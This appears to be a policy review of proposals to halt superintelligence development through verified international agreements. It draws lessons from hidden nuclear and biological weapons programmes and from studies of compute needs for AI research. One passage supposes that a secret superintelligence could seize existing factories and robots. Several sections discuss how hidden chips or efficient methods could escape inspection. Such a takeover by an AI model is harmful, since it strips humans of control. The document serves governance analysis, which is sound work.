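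The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also let any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "protective actions" against it, whether or not the country hosting the project has signed. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

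Under these terms, the United States would need China's agreement to inspect a suspicious Chinese data centre, but could claim a right to bomb the site. The treaty's last resort against a secret project in one of its two leading countries, both of which have nuclear weapons, is for the other to use force.

MIRI argues in its defence that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it. If inspections left them unsure, they would demand more intrusive ones and threaten to destroy the other country's AI infrastructure if that country refused. The reply calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat might well persuade a government that shared the fear, but one that thought the danger exaggerated might see a pretext for an attack and have more reason to hide what it was doing.

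During a long halt, nobody would know how far a hidden project could have got, either. Some people have suggested that the international authorities run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a violator has. MIRI is undecided about this idea. The shadow project could resemble a normal security test, or it could lead responsible people to build the dangerous AI they were trying to prevent.

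### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, favors keeping the legal projects ahead of any hidden one. It is a scenario, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead.

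The plan starts much like MIRI's. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Training pauses, then resumes at the inspected sites under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the countries would stop training again in the mid-2030s, with AI systems about as able as the best human experts, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

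Most of the improvement in this period comes from more compute, while regulators try to hold back new algorithms, largely because of secret projects. A spy can steal a new training method but not the hundred thousand chips in another country's inspected data centre, so if progress depends on hardware, it mostly stays where inspectors can see it.

The plan also warns against moving too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down, so governments should use the time while they have it. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, almost anyone could hide a project. Meanwhile, a government that had concealed a small share of its chips could keep working on them throughout the pause. By the plan's estimate, such an effort would need more than a decade to become decisive, so governments should finish the legal work by then.

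MIRI and the AI Futures Project make opposite recommendations about hidden chips. MIRI wants to stop the research that would make those chips more useful, while the AI Futures Project wants inspected projects to overtake whoever has them. That works only if the inspected projects are safe. MIRI thinks betting on this would be irresponsible, because the human-level systems that are supposed to solve the safety problem might be neither trustworthy nor controllable.

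In a discussion of Plan A, one reader proposed destroying a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years even if the agreement collapsed. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage while legal projects have far more chips, but if everyone else has stopped, it could make its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient over a decade and become the only project at the frontier.

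The reader was less afraid of a secret project, arguing that espionage would probably expose it, that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and that a secret superintelligence would have to build factories and robots that others would notice. Under Plan A, the superintelligence might instead take over existing factories and robots. Much of this disagreement depends on how long hidden chips would last and how much a very capable AI could do without an industrial base, and neither side offered much evidence on either.

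The same reader doubted that regulators could hold back progress in algorithms. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics suspect that its model has become cleverer. By the time American officials raise the matter, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The reader expected such regulation to halve the pace of progress at best and to favour whoever was most willing to bend the rules. MIRI's total ban on the most dangerous research would avoid some of the haggling, but its research office would still have to recognise forbidden advances.

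*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI 2040 scenario for treating the deal as only a way for each side to see what the other is doing. In the scenario, when American experts become alarmed by a Chinese method, the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. Inspections can reveal a dangerous experiment, but they don't determine which side has to give way.

### ControlAI's ban and the call for "pacing"

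Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, opposes an American ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, making better use of existing data centres or building new ones abroad. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall must come from cheaper and faster chips rather than better algorithms, but a ban on new data centres would not have prevented either improvement.

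Leahy and Alfour regard a domestic ban on superintelligence as unilateral disarmament, but would still support one, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it. Compute and current AI systems have military and economic uses, so Leahy and Alfour would limit them through international agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined. Members would monitor one another, and a country that broke the rules could face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour also say that countries have a right to defend themselves against anyone pursuing superintelligence.

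This answers the worry that honest countries would fall behind, but much of the policy still has to be drafted. Leahy and Alfour say that better algorithms would defeat a ban on data centres, yet they do not specify which research on algorithms governments should forbid. A government that adopted their policy would soon have to define that research, a problem MIRI has not solved.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter with a milder request. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say how much slower the pace should be or what would count as too fast.

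The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the request in a report and found the word "pacing" too vague. It proposes conditional thresholds. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult companies and outside experts on which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what point. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, wider use of existing AI or protection against misuse. IFP does not think current evidence justifies triggering such a plan, but it wants the plan ready because a government improvising after a crisis might choose a cruder measure, such as a general ban on data centres.

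One of IFP's criteria for a good policy is that it should not put cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, as rules that bind only Americans could. The report therefore recommends that intelligence agencies watch foreign AI projects more closely and learn to find large undeclared stocks of chips without the foreign country's help. IFP also wants to fund better verification technology. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide now work on it. The report warns that without better verification, governments might be unable to enforce a narrow limit and have to choose a complete pause.

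MIRI's draft argues against waiting for AI to reach a dangerous threshold before restricting research. Nobody can reliably say when a dangerous capability will appear, and a company might pass the threshold before anyone noticed. The draft says that large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. A plan that starts only when AI becomes dangerous would give them time to do so. But such a plan would be much less burdensome if the danger never arrived, and more governments might accept it.

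### Surveillance and harm to legitimate research

A serious objection to MIRI's draft treaty is that it threatens civil liberties. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their job changes and place permanent auditors in their companies. The draft says that penalties may have to be severe, and suggests that governments consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. In an urgent case, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days before the council approved the change, so a scientist's lawful project could become illegal overnight.

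The number of people affected depends on what the rules cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most large states could watch the company staff. If dangerous methods came to need only ordinary computers, governments would have a reason to watch many of the others.

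The paper replies that the present course threatens freedom more, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly between one and ten people at a private company, might gain unrivalled power. It also points out that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and it suggests narrow legal powers, shared international control and public reporting as safeguards. This is a good reply for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be accepting new police powers to guard against a danger they consider remote.

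The American precedents are not entirely reassuring either. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen creates it. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Until 1996, the United States used its arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption, which now protects ordinary banking and messages.

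Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that the authorities should stop underground research networks as firmly as they would stop someone enriching uranium in a garage. But enriching uranium takes raw material and equipment, while two researchers can break a ban on sharing algorithms by talking, so the police would have to monitor conversations to enforce the ban thoroughly.

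One participant in the Plan A discussion wanted to punish researchers for passing on new methods and, if possible, to outlaw AI laboratories and the training of new researchers. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' claims about safety, but he was willing to consider them if governments could limit the damage. Limits on what researchers can say could also protect a government's own dangerous project from criticism by independent experts.

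The draft is meant to spare useful science. It encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and the technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the training limits. Without an exemption, anyone planning a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data, use only methods on an approved list and obtain written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors. The draft expresses hope that damage outside AI will be negligible but acknowledges that the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad.

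### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

A treaty does not bind a country that refuses to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft treaty offers countries access to chips if they join and denies them chips if they don't. Its protective actions also apply to countries that stay out, but those countries have not promised to accept an attack on their data centres without retaliating.

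A commenter on MIRI's reply raised the case of Latin American drug cartels. They are rich, they like unusual technology and governments have failed to defeat them. If everyone else stopped, a cartel might see superintelligence as a way to gain supremacy. It could buy chips that no longer had a legal use and recruit researchers whose careers the ban had ended.

According to the reply, this is a good point, but chips would probably keep their legal value because owners could still use them to run existing models. The coalition would act against chip smuggling as it does against the smuggling of materials for weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to develop frontier AI, and most would face strong social pressure not to work for a cartel. For these reasons, a cartel is less likely than a state to build frontier AI. However, a cartel would need far less hardware and expertise to run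 a model that somebody else had trained.

### Discoveries that need few chips

Limits on hardware are least effective against ideas that work on a small computer. Citing Barnett's study of recent AI innovations, MIRI says that researchers developed about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Even if perfectly enforced, the draft's chip rules would therefore have held back only about a third of the innovations.

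MIRI argues that promising ideas still need large tests, which inspectors could catch. In monitored data centres, inspectors would compare the code for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with the list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Someone cheating could avoid the check by testing the idea on hidden chips, but would need a lot of them.

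A completely different approach to AI might not need large tests. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would fail if someone found an approach that used far less compute than today's methods.

Inspectors could even spread such a discovery. One participant in the Plan A discussion proposed keeping American and Chinese officials permanently inside each other's laboratories while forbidding researchers to publish. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could each use it in secret. The first participant agreed that this would be very bad news and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent. This participant thought restrictions on research were worth having mainly because they might delay the discovery.

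## Secret programmes in nuclear, biological and medical research

Physicists tried to stop publication of dangerous research long before anyone proposed it for AI. In early 1939 they realised that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to share their results privately and keep them from Germany. No law required this, but American and British colleagues agreed, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and a mistaken press report made them think the Americans had already published. In April 1939 the group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their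 governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt went better in June 1940, when German troops were overrunning France and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before they printed them. A committee of physicists decided which to withhold, and the government took no part. That spring Enrico Fermi had agreed, under protest, to keep back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

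### Georgy Flerov and the Manhattan Project

An attentive reader could notice the censorship. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In 1942, as a Red Army lieutenant, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, enclosing a sketch of a bomb, and then to Stalin.

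Soviet spies probably influenced Stalin's decision to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943 more than Flerov's letter did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin saw the letter. Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American effort shortly after June 1941, according to *Bomb geographies* by Högselius and Klüppelberg. Flerov had still reached the right conclusion from public evidence alone. His method depends on scientists normally publishing, so it would work less well on AI companies that already keep their best methods secret.

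The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, broke no ban, but it was kept secret from most of the people who might have overseen it. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, appeared on no maps, and staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The public found out that August, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Stalin then turned his small programme into a crash effort, and in 1946 Congress put American nuclear research under a civilian commission.

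### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids developing, producing or transferring biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. According to slides by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, a British draft had included verification and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both.

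The Soviet Union signed the treaty while preparing a new generation of weapons. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind a civilian biotechnology industry. In *Nuclear blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and that another 15,000 people worked at defence ministry sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of activity at any Biopreparat site.

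The managers did not trust most of these people with the secret. CISSM describes layered cover stories. Outsiders and junior staff heard that an institute did civilian research, better-informed staff heard that it worked on defences against biological weapons, and only a few had clearance to know that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist later said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Secrecy was almost as tight within the government, but when a Biopreparat official brought the foreign ministry a written denial in 1990, a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

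Western governments had reason to suspect Soviet cheating long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations complained six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected while attending a scientific conference. He described a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow privately in May 1990 and sent a team to Biopreparat sites the following January. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992. By CISSM's count, the Soviet Union had cheated successfully for 18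 years.

The Soviet leaders were motivated partly by a belief that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but according to Davis, they did not believe that the United States would be so foolish. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. Until mid-1971, American agencies had fed Soviet agents false reports that a secret programme continued. CISSM calls this "inconceivably stupid", though none of the available Politburo documents mentions the reports.

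Scientists' ambitions also mattered. Zilinskas describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, wanted money for molecular genetics and knew that the leadership was more willing to fund weapons than medicines. A researcher who wants a bigger laboratory can therefore help start a secret programme without caring much about its military purpose.

Exposure did not lead to permanent inspections. Russia allowed some visits but asked for access to American military laboratories in return, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1996. Diplomats then spent six years drafting a verification agreement, which the United States rejected in 2001. Prior (2026) reports in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty still had no independent inspection body in November 2026. The treaty's members are negotiating verification again before a review conference in 2027.

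### Iraq before 1991

Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits members without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these members' nuclear material, but before 1991 they checked only what a country had declared.

The physicist Jay Davis and the inspector David Kay joined the UN teams that searched Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, published in 1992, they estimated that Iraq had spent $5 billion to $10 billion on the programme over a decade and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. From 1982 Iraq developed a way of enriching uranium with large magnets. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, but Western experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to choose again. Much of the development took place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors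 regularly visited two reactors. The IAEA had seen speculation in the press about secret work but had no hard information.

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was exposed only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. During the war, an American plane happened to hit a building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and analysts realised that the site mattered when hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment from it. After the ceasefire, a defector described a huge uranium enrichment project. In June 1991, UN inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound, but the guards refused to let them in. The inspectors saw from a water tower that about 100 trucks were leaving through the back. They drove after the trucks and photographed the cargo, although Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted the enrichment work, and in September inspectors found documents in Baghdad proving that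 it was designing a bomb. More details came out after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled Iraq in 1995.

It is less clear how close Iraq came to building a bomb. At full capacity, Tarmiya would have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, but only 8 of the planned 70 separators were running when the war began. The site had produced about 600 grams of enriched uranium in total. Its average enrichment was 4 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 per cent. Davis and Kay did not know whether the Iraqis could have made the whole plant work.

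The failure meant that inspectors now had to look for undeclared material and activities as well as check that nobody was diverting declared material, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors much more information about a country's nuclear industry and access at short notice to any building on a nuclear site. By January 2021 it was in force in 136 states.

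The most harmful false alarm was also about Iraq. Davis and Kay warned in 1992 that a hidden centrifuge plant might remain and that Iraq would probably restart its programme if the world left it alone. In 1999 Christopher Davis wrote that the UN inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons. The American and British governments invaded in 2003, citing hidden weapons. Kay led the search for them, and in January 2004 he told the US Senate that almost everyone had been wrong. The search's final report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had deceived inspectors so often that many analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that it had become better at hiding things.

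### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's breach at Natanz was a failure to declare its work. *Revelations from inside Iran*, in The Christian Science Monitor, notes that the NPT allowed Iran to enrich uranium, but that the country had kept the work secret and the IAEA accused it of a "pattern of concealment". Construction of the underground plant started around 2000. An Iranian exile group announced its existence in August 2002, and Iran acknowledged it six months later. Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites reporting that US agencies had already suspected the site for about a year, based on images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA its coordinates before the announcement.

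Once inspectors were at Natanz, Iran could not enrich uranium to weapons grade there without their noticing. According to a briefing in The Nation's *Iran Bombshell*, American officials reasoned that Iran's obvious alternative was a second secret plant, and they and their allies spent several years looking for one. They found Fordow, in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom, and announced it on 25 September 2009. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) puts the start of construction between 2002 and 2004. Iran had failed to declare the plant and had defied UN resolutions ordering it to suspend enrichment.

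Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough, by an American estimate, for about one bomb a year. Inspectors arrived a month after the announcement and found no centrifuges installed. Iran had tried again despite the inspections at Natanz, but intelligence agencies had learned from those inspections what to look for, and they found Fordow before it could enrich any uranium.

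The exposure of Fordow helped to bring sanctions and then a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment. That agreement has collapsed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has since lost access to nearly all of them. Before the strikes it estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it does not know where that uranium is now. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency cannot even confirm the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this failure of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. It is still a warning for MIRI's proposal that countries may, as a last resort, bomb illegal data centres, because an attack can destroy equipment and leave outsiders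 knowing less about what survived.

### Biologists acting without a state

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese health ministry guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but set no clear criminal penalty. His project was much smaller than the state programmes, with eight couples recruited from March 2017. Chinese investigators later found that he had used a forged ethics approval.

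Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies before it became public. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate, said he was present in China when some of the couples gave their consent. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he did not want to be kept informed, but he remained an adviser to He's company for months. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had heard about the plans and urged caution or argued against them. None of these people told the public. Some thought they owed He confidentiality or believed they had talked him out of it, and it was unclear whom they should have told. Bill Joy's plan to control dangerous technology relied on scientists to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice, but in this case even people with little to lose did not do so.

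Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* broke the story of the gene-edited babies after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, had been preparing to publicise the births anyway, since he expected them to make him famous. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

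Biologists had shown much more restraint in 1974. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety precautions in February 1975. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and everyone could expect to resume soon. Scientists did later break the permanent rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team admitted using a piece of DNA before officials had certified it, and in 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

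The pause did not extend to the Soviet weapons laboratories. Biopreparat was starting to genetically engineer disease-causing organisms while Western biologists were debating whether the technique was safe. The open scientific community policed itself well, but it had no way to know about this work, let alone stop it.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have also held, as far as anyone knows. Dozens of countries passed them after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, said that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. There was little reason to break the bans, because cloning gives no military advantage, few people want it, and it often fails. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Compliance with these bans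 is therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat a ban on superintelligence.

### Whether bans produced hidden work

| Case | Rule in force | Time hidden | Route of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No ban; wartime secrecy | About 3 years from the public | Hiroshima; Soviet spies knew earlier |
| Soviet biological weapons | Ban without inspections | About 18 years | Defector |
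| Iraq's nuclear programme | Ban with inspections of declared material | About 9 years | War, defector and special inspections |
| Natanz | Duty to declare | About 2 years | Intelligence agencies and exile group |
| Fordow | Duty to declare; UN order to suspend enrichment | 5 to 7 years | Intelligence agencies |
| He Jiankui's gene editing | Ministry guidelines | About 20 months | Journalist using a public register |

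The Soviet case is the strongest evidence that a ban can push research into secrecy. Before the treaty, the defence ministry did the weapons work in its own establishments, and afterwards much of it moved behind a civilian front. According to Davis, the treaty also weakened Western monitoring, because governments trusted it enough to close intelligence desks and cut budgets just as the secret programme grew. But the ban did not create the programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928 and, by Zilinskas's account, decided to develop a new generation of them between 1969 and 1971, before anyone had signed the treaty.

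Iraq is a clearer case of pressure causing concealment, although the pressure was a bombing raid and not a ban. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had started the secret enrichment programme because Israel destroyed their declared reactor at Osirak in 1981. Davis and Kay are somewhat suspicious of this explanation, since nobody knows what Iraq had intended to do with the reactor.

There is at least as much evidence that restrictions reduced the total amount of work. The United States had been able to make 650 tons of biological agent a month at one plant before it stopped. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a history of nuclear inspections written to inform AI policy, reports that all but ten of the world's states are bound by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. It cites a count of seven states that pursued them anyway while members of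 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), none of which succeeded while still a member. Many of the other states never wanted nuclear weapons, so not all of this restraint is due to the treaty.

Restriction therefore reduced research but also led to some secret work, mostly by governments that badly wanted the weapon or feared a rival. This is encouraging if the danger from AI grows with the number of projects. If a single well-funded project could cause a catastrophe, the Soviet biological weapons programme is the more relevant precedent. It employed about 65,000 people across Biopreparat and the defence ministry sites, so a secret project can be large.

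No programme in the table was first exposed by routine inspections, but inspections have sometimes caught states cheating. Baker notes that the first IAEA inspections of North Korea found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The diplomacy that followed failed, and North Korea later left the NPT and built a bomb. Baker also finds no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Additional Protocol was in force. But the protocol has had few tests, because almost no state under it is known to have sought nuclear weapons.

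### Programmes that nobody found

The table can include only programmes that somebody discovered. If a programme began in 1990 and is still secret, its absence makes the average time hidden look too short. Small efforts that failed and left no records are also missing. Nobody can calculate what share of secret programmes are discovered, because the total is unknown.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain unknown. A government usually wants others to know about its bomb, since an unknown weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. Secrets also tend to come out when leaders or their interests change, as happened in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. Yet among the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce them.

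These reasons are weaker for AI. A government could use a secret AI system for espionage, cyberattacks or further research without revealing that the system exists. A change of leadership might eventually expose the project, but probably not within the few years in which it could become dangerous.

Even the secret programmes that were discovered are still not fully understood. Davis wrote that the Soviet Union had long-range missiles ready to carry plague, but CISSM says no such missile system existed. The 900-page history reviewed in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* could not establish whom the weapons were meant to attack. Historians have been unable to settle such questions even after defections, site visits and a public confession, so an inspector with a few satellite images should not expect certainty about a project still under way.

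### How the nuclear and AI footprints compare

Baker explains that nuclear inspectors can concentrate on tracking uranium and plutonium, because both are rare and radioactive, and getting them into a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium at three suspected sites. Anyone looking for AI projects lacks this great advantage, since AI chips are not radioactive and trained models leave no particles behind.

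Small AI experiments, which may need only eight chips, are much easier to hide than uranium enrichment, since even Fordow needed tunnels and room for thousands of centrifuges. Frontier training is more comparable to enrichment. The Tarmiya plant had a 175-megawatt electricity substation, which could supply about 135,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, somewhat more than the 100,000 chips in the data centre discussed earlier.

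Tarmiya also shows that a site's size alone does not reveal its purpose. Western analysts knew about the site during the war but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles, because they had dismissed the enrichment method it used. A large data centre would be as easy to see and perhaps easier to misunderstand, since thousands of chips can serve ordinary customers one month and train a forbidden model the next. Centrifuges have made nuclear programmes easier to hide. Davis and Kay considered it relatively easy to hide 1,000 or more centrifuges, enough to supply several bombs a year. More efficient AI methods could similarly make a project easier to hide by letting it use a smaller building.

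Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as past nuclear checks, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets, and governments would need to set up an initial system they could expand quickly. The conclusion covers training on thousands of specialised chips, not experiments on a handful.

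AI projects may differ from these programmes more in time than in electricity use. Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years without producing enough uranium for a bomb, so the world had time to discover its mistake and write stronger rules. A frontier training run takes months once the data centre is ready. If an AI project took as long to find as Natanz, the quickest of the state programmes to be exposed after it broke a treaty, it could finish training before anyone identified the site.

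## How much computing power and expertise AI research needs

A secret project that aims only to invent a better training method can be much smaller than one that trains a frontier model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much smaller by studying the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose them because they were the most capable open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. From these descriptions and those of three earlier models they built on, he listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text.

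For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including versions with one part removed to test whether that part mattered. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any FLOP. Most of those nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, but some need many chips at once. The developers of one method for dividing a training run among chips used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

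### What a cap on hardware would have stopped

Other researchers cite the study as evidence that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s and about two-thirds needed fewer than 16. Barnett's table supports both figures, but only for the 23 innovations whose hardware he could determine. Of those, 13 used less than eight H100s' worth, 15 used less than 16, and one used exactly 16.

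The 13 innovations with no hardware figure include most of those that needed the most computation. Nine of them used so many FLOP that eight H100s, running at 35 per cent of their maximum speed, would have needed about nine months or more. If all 13 took more than 16 H100s, the share of the whole list that used fewer than eight would fall to 36 per cent, and the share that used fewer than 16 would fall to 42 per cent. The count by total FLOP is more reliable because it covers all 36 innovations. Half used less than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and two-thirds used less than 10<sup>22</sup>.

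Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects American export controls to do little to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of work. His estimate that a cap of eight H100s would have blocked about half of the 36 innovations overstates the effect, because researchers could run the same chips for longer. In a year, eight H100s could do the computation for 29 of them. Some of those 29 are methods for coordinating large clusters, which nobody can test properly on eight chips, but a group with eight chips has little use for them.

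The study may also underestimate how much compute research needs. It counts the experiments that researchers published but leaves out failures, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept private. The FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold each year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough for a cap to matter.

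But researchers with plenty of chips tend to use them, so part of the rise may reflect how many chips they had rather than how many they needed. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods suited to small systems.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score.

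Together, all the changes tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a surprisingly small factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100.

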